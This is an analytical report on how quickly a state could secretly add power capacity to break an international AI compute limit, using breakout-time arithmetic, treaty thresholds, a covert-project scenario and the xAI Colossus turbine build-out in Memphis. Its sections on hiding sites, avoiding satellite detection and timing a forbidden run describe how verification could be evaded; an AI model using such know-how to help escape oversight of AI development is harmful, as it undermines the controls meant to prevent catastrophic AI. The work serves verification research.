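# How Fast a State Could Add Hidden Power Capacity for AI

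## What breakout speed means and how megawatts become computing

Breakout speed is how quickly a state that has accepted a limit could secretly break it and get the forbidden result before anyone stops it. In an agreement on artificial intelligence, that result would most likely be a new and very capable AI model. Developers make such models in data centers, buildings full of specialized chips that run for weeks or months while the model learns from data. This process is a training run, and its size is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the chips perform.

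States might want a limit because some of the risks cross borders. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) name two such risks, easier access to weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control over AI systems. They argue that even rivals could agree to restraint for these reasons, but that each would hesitate if the other could continue in secret, since limiting only itself might leave it weaker. The parties would therefore need to check that declared computing is used as its owners claim and rule out hidden AI data centers.

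Electricity use is one of the better clues to a hidden data center. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, compares the power use of a site with hundreds of thousands of chips to that of a small city. A site that uses this much power needs a grid connection or its own generators, and outsiders have some chance of seeing either.

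Few proposals cap megawatts directly. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international control of AI, and the four that name a threshold all set it in FLOP, though some also cap processing speed. Power is a proxy for these quantities, because a site's power supply limits how many chips it can run and the chips limit how many FLOP it can produce. A power threshold can also trigger reporting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that a registry might include every data center that draws more than one megawatt (MW).

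Scher and Thiergart would still rather track chips than search for data centers. Few factories make the chips, while tens of thousands of data centers exist and most have nothing to do with AI. Several small sites can also share one training run. If every chip were monitored from the factory onward, undeclared power would matter very little. It matters because millions of chips already exist, and a state could keep some of them out of the count. From here on, undeclared or hidden capacity means electrical capacity that serves AI chips and that its owner has not reported as an agreement requires.

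No binding international limit on AI computing or data-center power was in force in late November 2026. Three diplomatic efforts came closest. The US and China had agreed to a dialogue that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump and Xi had reached an understanding on human control of military AI, but it appeared in no written statement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). UN talks on autonomous weapons had ended without a commitment to binding rules (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

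### Breakout time and warning time

The term "breakout" comes from nuclear arms control. The 2015 deal between Iran and six world powers was designed around breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it dropped its commitments. Before the deal, American officials estimated this at two to three months. The negotiators cut Iran's stock of uranium and its number of centrifuges, the machines that enrich it, to raise the estimate to about a year, which would give inspectors time to notice and governments time to act. The estimate did not include the time needed to build a weapon.

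For AI, breakout time runs from a state's decision to break the limit to the end of a training run above it. The end of the run is a sensible endpoint because, until then, cutting the power stops the violation. Afterwards, the state can copy the finished model's files to another building, and the data center matters much less. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that a regime which finds a forbidden run only after training and copying "provides information, not a warning."

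Warning time is the part of the breakout time that remains after other parties have detected the violation. Three quantities fix it:

- C, the time from the decision to power-on, when the hidden site starts computing;
- R, the time the training run takes;
- D, the time from the decision to detection.

Breakout time is C + R, and so

Warning time = C + R − D

The agreement works only if the breakout time is longer than the time the other parties need to confirm what they have seen and respond. Confirmation can be the slow part. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the number of inspections limited how often one side could check in person. A warm building that uses a lot of power raises the same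 difficulty, because it could be a factory rather than a data center.

Suppose a state decides to break a limit. It needs ten months to get a hidden site running (C = 10) and four months to train the model (R = 4), so its breakout time is fourteen months. Foreign analysts spot the site eight months after the decision (D = 8), so warning time is 10 + 4 − 8 = 6 months. If the other parties need two months to confirm the finding and three to agree on a response and carry it out, they finish one month before the training would end, and the agreement holds.

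If the state instead rents generators on trailers, C falls to five months. With everything else unchanged, warning time falls to 5 + 4 − 8 = 1 month, and the response comes four months too late. Analysts find the site on the same date as before, but by then the run has been going for three months.

The state could also go back to its slow ten-month build and make the site twice as large. Training time is roughly the run's total FLOP divided by the FLOP per second the whole cluster achieves, so doubling the chips would at best halve it. R falls to two months and warning time to four, again less than the five the response needs. Extra hidden megawatts therefore shorten the breakout, as faster building does, if the larger site takes no longer to build and is no easier to see. Both conditions are doubtful. A bigger or more hurried project probably attracts more attention, which lowers D.

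The result also depends on when the clock starts. A state that has already put up a large building with a large grid connection for a permitted purpose has done much of the work before it decides to cheat. Its C may then be only months or weeks, and there was no earlier violation for anyone to detect.

Some agreements would cap processing speed, which would forbid the hidden cluster itself. The violation would then be complete as soon as the cluster is switched on, so R no longer matters and the other parties have to notice the cluster during construction.

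### Lead times and the critical path

To train AI models, a hidden site needs electrical power, chips, network equipment to link them, a building, and cooling. Each of these has a lead time, the time from placing an order or starting construction to having it in service. Some steps can run in parallel, but others cannot start until earlier ones finish. The critical path is the chain of steps that sets the earliest finishing date, and speeding up a step outside it does not bring that date forward.

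If generators take three months, refitting a building and its cooling takes six, and chips take nine, all starting on the same day, then C is nine months plus the time for installation and testing. Getting the generators in six weeks would not shorten it. If the state already has the chips in a warehouse, the building becomes the constraint, and if it also owns a suitable building, the three months for generators become the constraint. The speed of adding power matters most in this last case, which is plausible because Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million AI chips cannot be traced to an owner.

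The building also has to keep the machines close together. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines a cluster of 100,000 H100s. (The H100 is the Nvidia chip that researchers use as the standard unit of AI computing. An H100-equivalent is any quantity of hardware with the same processing speed.) Such a cluster needs hundreds of network switches at the racks and dozens more above them. Between racks, copper links work up to about 3 meters and optical links up to roughly 50.

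The site also needs technicians on hand. Teague and colleagues note that when Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Partly for this reason, they think a cheating state would be more likely to use a disguised or underground site on land than one on the seabed. The interruptions are also a reason to expect training on a hurried, secret cluster to take longer than calculated.

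### From megawatts to chips

To estimate how much computing hidden power capacity can support, divide it by the power needed per H100-equivalent. Published figures for that power differ about fivefold, and much of the difference comes from what each figure includes.

An H100 chip alone draws 700 watts, the figure used in *An International Agreement*. Servers usually hold eight chips, along with ordinary processors, network cards and power supplies. An eight-chip H100 server needs up to 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per chip, which gives Scher and Thiergart's figure of about 130 MW for 100,000 H100s. Teague and colleagues add the network switches and get about 150 MW; they allow 200 MW for a cluster built with newer, denser hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten use 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 kilowatt each. They cite the same Nvidia server datasheet as Scher and Thiergart, so the difference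 from 1.3 kilowatts looks like rounding.

The outlying estimate comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) considered a US national project that pools the country's AI chips by the end of 2027. They projected 27 million H100-equivalents on 7.4 gigawatts (7,400 MW), or only 0.27 kilowatts each.

| Source | What the figure covers | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents on 100 MW |
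|---|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement* | The chip alone | 0.7 | 143,000 |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | A working site, in round numbers | 1.0 | 100,000 |
| Scher and Thiergart | Complete servers | 1.3 | 77,000 |
| Teague and colleagues | Servers and network switches | 1.5 | 67,000 |
| Berg and Ho | Projected chips up to 2027, at 40 percent utilization | 0.27 | 365,000 |

Berg and Ho list their assumptions, so readers can retrace their calculation. They start from the same 1,275 watts per chip and add 10 percent for cooling and electrical losses, which gives about 1,400. Multiplying by a utilization of 0.4 gives about 560. The remaining drop, to 274 watts, comes from their assumption that chips become 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, which halves the power needed for a given amount of computing in a little over two years.

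The efficiency gain is a fair assumption for a project that buys new chips. The utilization factor is harder to accept for a hidden site. Chips in a training run typically complete well under half the operations they could in theory, and Berg and Ho use the same 0.4 when they estimate the size of a run. But a chip doing 40 percent of its theoretical work still draws much more than 40 percent of its rated power, and the builder has to supply the peak load in any case. Without the utilization factor, their projection comes to about 18.5 gigawatts, or 0.69 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. This removes most of the disagreement in the table, leaving roughly the difference between old and new chips.

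A second correction runs the other way. All the figures except Berg and Ho's describe mainly IT power, the power the computers draw. A grid connection or a row of generators has to deliver facility power, which also covers cooling and electrical losses. A modern site may lose only the 10 percent that Berg and Ho assume. Teague and colleagues note that cooling and ventilation have taken some 25 to 40 percent of the electricity in older air-cooled buildings. A badly cooled building with a 100 MW supply might therefore have 60 to 75 MW left for its computers, enough for about 46,000 to 58,000 actual H100s. A well-built site with the same supply could run about 70,000, or perhaps the equivalent of twice that many with chips two years newer.

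When the equipment at a hidden site is unknown, one kilowatt of facility power per H100-equivalent is a reasonable middle estimate. At that rate, 10 megawatts would power about 10,000 H100-equivalents, 100 megawatts about 100,000, and 1,000 megawatts about a million. Each of these figures could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

The computing that each megawatt supports also grows over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement in computing per watt of about 1.6 times a year, faster than the 1.4 in Berg and Ho. Over three years, computing per megawatt would grow about 4.1 times at the first rate and 2.7 times at the second. A cap written in megawatts would loosen by the same factor unless the parties kept lowering it or kept new chips away from hidden sites.

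## How much hidden power would break the proposed agreements

Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would monitor electricity use to help find undeclared sites, but none sets a limit in megawatts. The amount of hidden power that would break an agreement therefore has to be estimated from its limits on computing. The estimates here use the middle figure of one kilowatt of facility power per H100-equivalent.

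The limits are powers of ten. 10²⁴ is a 1 followed by 24 zeros, and adding one to the exponent multiplies the number by ten.

### What the proposals forbid

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes the lowest limit on training runs. It would ban every new run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and neither for smaller ones.

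That ceiling is low by current standards. The MIRI researchers estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so both would have been illegal. They chose a low number because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because they think a ceiling set too high would do far more harm than one set too low. People could keep using existing models.

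The draft would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, fit in two ordinary servers and draw about 20 kilowatts.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Compute Pause Button, which combines caps built into chips, a registry of who holds the chips, and controls on production and export. Its figure of 10²⁵ FLOP looks firmer in summaries than in the paper, which mentions it as an example of the numbers regulators cite, an initial ceiling above which a run would get closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap and Barten list the same figure as the threshold for an outright ban. Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so the stricter reading may well be the intended one, and the calculations below use it.

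Two other proposals from 2025, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, have a much higher ceiling. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, both would require a license for training at 10²⁵ FLOP or more and ban it above 10²⁷. Both would also cap processing speed, at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second in *A Narrow Path* and 10²⁰ in *Keep the Future Human*.

In practice, a limit on computing speed is close to a limit on power. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so 10¹⁹ FLOP per second corresponds to 10,000 H100s, which draw about 10 MW.

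| Proposal | Bans training above | Requires a license or monitoring above | Speed or chip limits, with approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement* | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents (0.016 MW) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | License above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second (0.1 MW), ban above 10¹⁹ (10 MW) |
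| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | License above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (1 MW), ban above 10²⁰ (100 MW) |

The power figures in the last column will shrink by about half every two years as chips improve.

### How long a forbidden run would take

Filling in the speed and utilization of the chips gives:

Training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4)

The 0.4 is the utilization that Berg and Ho assume. Each megawatt powers 1,000 chips and so delivers 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

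| Hidden power | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 MW | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 100 MW, at 0.27 kW per H100-equivalent | 2 hours | 19 hours | 78 days |

The shortest times are unrealistic because a million chips could not share such a small run efficiently, and setting up and testing the software would take far longer than 42 minutes. The longer times are rough estimates. If a hurried site reached only 20 percent utilization, all the times would double.

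The last row uses Berg and Ho's projection for a project with the newest chips, which shortens a 10²⁷ FLOP run at 100 MW from 290 days to 78. That is probably too fast for a hidden site. Without their doubtful utilization discount on power, the same run would take about 200 days.

The table also shows how much power a state would need to finish within a given time. Finishing within three months would take about 0.3 MW for 10²⁴ FLOP, 3 MW for 10²⁵ and 320 MW for 10²⁷. Finishing within a year would take about 0.08, 0.8 and 80 MW.

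Under the MIRI ceiling, a state could finish a forbidden run in three months with about 320 H100s. At the price above, the chips would cost about $10 million, and many commercial buildings already have a grid connection large enough to run them. How fast the state can build power plants or substations hardly matters, because it does not need any. In the warning-time formula, C is only the time to gather and install the chips, and R is a few months at most.

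This is why the MIRI draft focuses so heavily on chips. A group using only 16 H100-equivalents would need 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts, but almost five years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban starts. To break the ban in a useful time, it would have to collect hundreds of chips in one place or link many small clusters, and the other parties might notice the missing chips even if they never noticed the electricity use.

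A ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP is harder to break with hidden power, since 320 MW is the output of a medium-sized power station. Suppose a state has 100 MW of hidden capacity and starts training at once. With no more power, it finishes after about 290 days. If it adds another 900 MW after six months and uses all of it for the same run, it finishes on about day 191. If the extra power arrives after two months, it finishes on about day 83. In this example, each day sooner that the extra power arrives brings the end of the run forward by 0.9 days.

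The state would also need another 900,000 H100-equivalents for the larger site. That is close to all the chips that Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can trace to an owner, and a single state is unlikely to hold all of them. For runs this large, chips could easily become the constraint before power does.

A 100 MW site would run at ten times the speed limit proposed by Miotti and colleagues, so switching it on would break their agreement. A developer who stayed just under that limit would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Under Aguirre's higher limit, the same developer would need only about 290 days, so a site of legal size could complete an illegal run in less than a year. The site would at least be licensed by then under Aguirre's proposal, unless its owner had hidden it.

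### What a low ceiling protects

A 10 MW site could break the MIRI ceiling in three days, but that does not by itself make it the worse ceiling, because a model trained with just over 10²⁴ FLOP would not be very valuable today. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much, and anyone can download it. If dangerous capabilities need something like 10²⁷ FLOP, a state with 10 MW would need almost eight more years to reach them after breaking the rule.

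The gap between the two shrinks with time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. *An International Agreement* uses an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would need 10²⁴ in a little over six years.

A state could exploit this by waiting to train. With 10 MW, a model that requires 10²⁷ FLOP today would take almost eight years to train if the state began immediately. If it waited two years, the requirement would fall ninefold and the run would take about eleven months, so the state would finish in less than three years, including the wait.

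This calculation assumes that algorithms keep improving as fast under an agreement as before, which is doubtful if the agreement bans large experiments. It also uses an average rate, although progress sometimes comes in jumps. The MIRI researchers cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, alone reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of normal progress. Another such invention could make a safe ceiling unsafe with little warning. The MIRI researchers therefore want to restrict research on training methods too, though they say they dislike the idea. Al Ramiah and colleagues would instead have a panel of experts lower the ceiling as methods improve, using broad tests of what models can do with a given amount of computing.

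### The covert project in Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes a hidden project. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to regulate AI together, which delays superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments would control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centers that the other side can audit. The plan relies on finding 98.5 percent of existing chips. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, contributed some of the scenario's text, so his summary is well informed but not independent.

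The missing 1.5 percent is the allowance for cheating. A supplement to the scenario estimates, with 80 percent confidence, that a competent Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before the agreement could get between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Alexander's figure is therefore at the pessimistic end of the range. The median estimate was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, without adjusting for the chance that someone discovers the project later.

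The scenario assumes a project smaller than the median, with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, which would need 500 MW at one kilowatt each. Many of the chips would be newer and more efficient than the H100 by the time of the agreement, so about 350 MW might be enough. The median project would need between 1,000 and 1,500 MW. In the scenario's worst case, a Chinese project is beneath a hydroelectric dam, which is a sensible place to hide a load of this size because the electricity would not have to travel over the public grid.

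By the arithmetic above, 500,000 H100-equivalents could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run in about 58 days. But Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project expects a hidden project to need more than a decade.

The 58 days are the time to finish one large training run, while the decade is the time to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own successors so quickly that the hidden project gains a decisive strategic advantage. That would take a long series of experiments and many training runs. At the start of 2029 in the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents. About half of them are used for AI research, which is 200 times as many as the hidden project has. If progress depends mainly on computing, the hidden project falls steadily behind.

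The plan depends heavily on that condition because it requires companies to publish their research, which would let a hidden project read about every new method. The AI Futures Project tries to limit the damage by slowing algorithmic progress and getting most gains from additional chips, which can't leak the way ideas do.

In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that this would not be enough. He thought researchers would probably discover and publish an algorithm so efficient that modest hardware could run a superhuman system, which would make the rules on large data centers useless. He wanted legal limits on sharing research. Another participant replied that secrecy would also be a problem, because if only the American and Chinese governments knew such an algorithm, each could run it in secret, and the agreement would survive only if both were convinced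 that running it was too dangerous. Neither participant offered a way to deal with a very efficient algorithm, and they disagreed about how likely one is and how much delay secrecy would provide.

The AI Futures Project and MIRI researchers also disagree about how to count hidden chips. The AI Futures Project treats them mostly as a share of the world's total, so 100,000 hidden chips would matter little in a world with 200 million but much more if governments had scrapped nearly all the rest. The MIRI researchers argue in *An International Agreement* that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. The share is the right measure if the danger is that a rival will overtake everyone else. But if a single forbidden model could cause a catastrophe, the absolute number matters, because a hidden project needs only enough chips to train that model, however many the rest of the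 world has.

The MIRI researchers think that if governments dismantled both the existing chips and the factories, a state might need a decade or more to build the chips and factories it needed to start again. They would still let monitored chips remain in use, to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and they accept that this would make breakout faster. The decade estimate also assumes that the state starts with nothing. A state that had hidden 100,000 chips before the scrapping would skip most of that time.

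### A limit set by breakout time

A September 2026 proposal would reverse the order of all these schemes by setting the breakout time first, as in the Iran deal, and then choosing limits on models and chips that would produce it. The target is at least two to three years to get from the most capable model the agreement permits to one that can improve itself without human help or help someone attack people with a biological weapon.

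One reason for such a long period is that AI progress speeds itself up. A capable model helps researchers build a better one, whereas enriched uranium does not help a state enrich more uranium. The last fifth of the way to a dangerous system should therefore take less time than the fifth before it, and a ceiling that looks safely below the danger could leave very little time. Another reason is that estimates of the speed of AI progress are poor. If negotiators aim for three years and are badly wrong, they might still have one year, which is roughly what slow institutions need to react. If they aim for one year, the same proportional error would leave them four months.

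Limits on chips and limits on models can substitute for each other under this scheme. Governments could permit stronger models if they also cut the number of chips anyone may hold, and they could tighten either limit if a better training method leaked.

The author believes full self-improvement is only one to two years away at the current pace. If so, a target of two to three years is already out of reach unless governments move the starting point back, so the proposal suggests destroying the files of the strongest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. This could set progress back only as far as the best model that anyone can already download, which the author puts just six to eight months behind the leaders. Deleting the leading models would therefore gain less than a year, and most of the extra time would have to come from fewer chips.

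Breakout time would also be hard to measure. Inspectors can count chips and estimate FLOP, but a breakout time is a forecast, and governments that distrust each other would have good reason to dispute it. The arguments of Al Ramiah and colleagues apply here. They reject tests of dangerous capabilities as the main trigger for a pause, because such tests cannot detect a failure that nobody has thought of, and they prefer a limit on computing that experts revise. A practical compromise would be to use breakout time to decide how strict the limits should be, and to write the limits in chips and FLOP.

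If a state already has its hidden site ready, C is zero and the training run takes up the whole breakout time. For a dangerous model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP, the run lasts at least two years only if the site has less than about 40 MW, and at least three years only if it has less than about 26 MW. Satellites can probably find most sites of that size, since they become unreliable only at around 10 MW. If the model needs 10²⁶ FLOP, the limits fall to about 4 MW for two years and 2.6 MW for three, and a site that small could escape notice.

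## Memphis: a data center in a disused factory, run on mobile turbines

Colossus is a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's company xAI opened in 2024 to train its chatbot, Grok. According to *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by the energy-data firm Cleanview, utilities had suggested that powering the first computers would take years. xAI moved into an empty appliance factory and parked gas turbines outside. The company, which SpaceX bought in 2026, never hid the data center but said little about the turbines, and outsiders spent two years counting them. Their records show when xAI took several steps that a cheating state would also have to take.

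### From factory to data center in about four months

The former Electrolux factory stands in an industrial park with a steel mill and a large gas-fired power plant, so heavy utility lines were close by. MLGW (2025), a public update from the city utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, lists a 16-inch gas main and a 20-inch water main that were there before xAI arrived. The factory's old substation next door gave xAI a little electricity to start with.

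Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a timeline based on satellite images, company statements and permit files, dates the start of construction to 24 April 2024, when a new road appeared at the site. The public learned of the project on 5 June, when the local Chamber of Commerce announced the "world's largest supercomputer." By then local officials had been negotiating with xAI in private for months, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. The Center represents opponents of the project in court, so its account is partisan, but it gives dates that others can check.

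xAI says that it built the first system in 122 days and doubled it in another 92, to about 200,000 chips, as Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* reports. The first claim fits the outside evidence fairly well. Epoch AI estimates that 100,000 H100s were in place by 2 September 2024, 131 days after the new road appeared. The second claim fits less well, because Epoch AI dates the 200,000 chips to 17 February 2025, which is 168 days later. The company may have counted until it installed the chips and Epoch AI until it used them.

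Nvidia says xAI took 19 days from the arrival of the first rack to the start of training. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive AI data center gets unlocked* instead gives 19 days as the time xAI took to set up the whole supercomputer, which Nvidia's chief executive says usually takes four years. If the company figures of 19 and 122 days are both right, xAI spent roughly the first 100 days getting the building, power and cooling ready. A state with its chips already in a warehouse would have had to do the same work, so having the chips would not have saved it much time.

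### The grid connection

When Colossus opened in July 2024, the grid could supply only 8 MW, enough for 5,000 to 6,000 H100s. According to MLGW's *xAI FAQ*, the utility planned to raise this to 50 MW by 1 August by adding circuit breakers to the old substation. The local broadcaster WREG reported a cost of only $760,000.

The next 100 MW took longer. xAI had to pay for a new substation and line upgrades, and agree to cut its use when regional demand was high. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that supplies Memphis, had to approve any load above 100 MW. Its board did so on 7 November 2024, according to *TVA backs Elon Musk plan to power ‘world’s largest supercomputer’* (Camacho, 2024). By 5 May 2025, eleven months after the public announcement and six after the board's vote, the site was receiving 150 MW, of which 142 MW came through the new substation.

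xAI then built another substation for a further 150 MW. Epoch AI's images show it apparently complete but unconnected in September 2025, and connected by February 2026.

| Date | Grid supply | Turbines on site | Power drawn by the computers (Epoch AI's estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 8 MW | Present, number unknown | Not estimated |
| September 2024 | 50 MW | At least 18 | 139 MW |
| Spring 2025 | 150 MW | 35 (421 MW) | 278 MW |
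| Spring 2026 | 300 MW | 12 (198 MW) | 340 MW |

The September 2024 row is safer to read as the date the chips were installed than as the date the whole cluster had power. The grid could cover barely a third of the estimated load, so turbines must have supplied at least 90 MW if all the chips were running. Tom's Hardware described the TVA vote in November as the step that would let all 100,000 chips run at once.

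### How a mobile turbine works as a stopgap

A gas turbine compresses air, burns natural gas in it and uses the hot exhaust to spin a generator. Aircraft engines work on the same principle, and some of the turbines xAI bought later are rebuilt aircraft engines. A mobile unit stays on its trailer while it runs.

Cleanview puts the common turbine models at 16.5 MW and 35 MW, and the rebuilt aircraft engines at 50 MW. The 35 turbines at the factory averaged about 12 MW each, while the later fleet in Mississippi averaged about 26 MW.

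Hooking up one trailer probably takes hours or days, but the supporting work takes longer. The turbines need a gas pipe with enough capacity, and xAI paid for an 8-inch branch off the existing main at the factory. They also need cables, switches and transformers to carry the power to the computers.

The example with the clearest dates is a former power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, which an xAI subsidiary bought on 16 July 2025. According to a later lawsuit, installation of the turbines began on 1 August. Epoch AI saw several turbines, not yet fully connected, in a satellite image of 8 September, and by 19 October they looked ready. The first trailer-mounted turbines therefore arrived about two weeks after the purchase, and connecting the first group took up to eleven weeks. The site still had high-voltage lines and was close to a TVA gas plant, so a bare field would probably have taken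 longer.

Turbines are also poorly suited to AI training, because thousands of chips work and pause together and the load can jump faster than a turbine can follow. According to a CNBC film summarized in *xAI Got Permits for 15 Turbines and Ran 35* (Owen, 2026), this load damaged the turbines at Colossus, and xAI went back to the grid with turbines and batteries as backup. The account is second-hand, but it would explain why xAI bought so many batteries.

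*Musk’s Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries* (Tom's Hardware) reports 150 MW of Tesla Megapacks, which are large battery units, at the site in 2025. Cleanview lists 324 MW for May 2025 and 120 MW from later satellite images, partly because it assumes less power per unit in the later count. Whatever the correct figure, batteries only store energy, so they can smooth the load or cover a short outage, but another source has to charge them.

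xAI installed far more generating capacity than its computers needed. In spring 2025 the factory had 571 MW of turbines and grid supply for an estimated 278 MW of computers. In mid-2026 the Southaven plant had about 1,775 MW of turbines for an estimated 946 MW. Cooling and electrical losses explain part of the gap, since Epoch AI puts them at 20 to 50 percent on top of IT power. The rest is presumably for breakdowns, maintenance and units that were not yet connected. At this ratio, a hidden site with 100 MW of computers and no grid supply would need about 190 MW of turbines, or between six and twelve trailers of 16.5 to 35 MW each.

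The turbines are also dirty and loud. In a lawsuit over Southaven, the plaintiffs estimated that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, which form smog, and 180 tons of fine particles a year. According to the Southern Environmental Law Center, a study using NASA data found that nitrogen dioxide around the Memphis factory was 3 percent higher after xAI arrived. A rise that small in an industrial area would not by itself reveal a data center. Noise is easier to notice. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* describes a constant drone in homes near the Southaven plant, which a $7 million sound wall does little to reduce.

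### How outsiders counted the turbines

Residents noticed the turbines at the factory within two months of the June 2024 announcement. On 1 August the Southern Environmental Law Center asked the county health department for any air permits for the site, and the department found none. The Center reported at least 18 turbines in a letter of 26 August and urged the department to investigate. xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025.

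On 9 April 2025 the Center photographed the site from an aircraft and counted 35 turbines. Memphis's mayor replied that only 15 were running. The Center flew over again on 24 April with a thermal camera, and the images showed at least 33 of the 35 giving off heat (Oil & Gas Watch, *Natural gas power grab for Musk AI data center in Memphis*). The Center put their combined capacity at 421 MW.

A thermal image can prove that a turbine is on but is much weaker evidence of its output. The 35 turbines and the 150 MW from the grid could together have supplied far more than the 330 to 420 MW the site probably needed. Some turbines must have been running well below full power, unless Epoch AI's estimate of the load is much too low.

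The permit application was also incomplete rather than plainly false. Gas Outlook notes that the 15 turbines in it were the ones xAI wanted to keep permanently. The company said temporary turbines needed no permit, and the county agreed. After the Center threatened to sue in June 2025, xAI removed the unpermitted turbines, and in July the county approved the 15 permanent ones.

The pattern repeated itself at Southaven, with larger numbers.

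| Date | Number xAI had disclosed | Other counts |
|---|---|---|
| Memphis, April 2025 | 15, in the permit application | 35 from the air, at least 33 of them hot |
| Southaven, April 2026 | 27, in January | 33, by the groups suing xAI |
| Southaven, May 2026 | 27, in January | 46 by the state regulator, then 59 from satellite images |
| Southaven, July 2026 | 27, in January | 69 by the state regulator |

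The figure of 27 was probably correct when xAI gave it, since the lawsuit also lists 27 turbines installed by 18 December 2025. It went out of date as more trailers arrived. Cleanview's satellite count of 59 later gained some support from emails between regulators and xAI's consultants that gave the same number, according to a Reuters report relayed in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026). An agreement under which states declared their generators once a year would have missed more than half of this fleet.

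### The second data center and its power plant across the state line

In March 2025 the Chamber of Commerce announced that xAI would build Colossus 2 in another existing building, a large one on Tulane Road in Memphis. The site had neither a large grid connection nor a large gas pipe. The utility and xAI discussed 260 to 1,100 MW of grid power, but by May the utility had not received a final request to study.

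xAI put the turbines at the old Southaven power plant, just across the state line, and ran cables to the data center. Between 1 August and 18 December 2025 it installed about 495 MW of turbines there, a little over 100 MW a month. By July 2026 the plant had about 1,775 MW, so the pace over the following seven months was closer to 180 MW a month.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the start of land clearing to 28 February 2025 and the first cluster, with 239 MW of IT power, to 19 October, less than eight months later. It estimates that IT power rises to 490 MW in April 2026 and to 946 MW in June, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 0.85 kW of IT power per H100-equivalent, or 1.0 to 1.3 kW with cooling and losses, so the middle estimate of 1 kW looks reasonable or slightly low for this hardware.

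These estimates rest partly on the size of the cooling equipment, a method that can be wrong by a factor of two, as 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* explains. Epoch AI also used figures from SpaceX's stock-market filing. The estimates are still a useful check on Musk's claims. When Colossus 2 officially opened in January 2026, Musk claimed 1 GW, but satellite images showed cooling for only about 350 MW, according to ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026).

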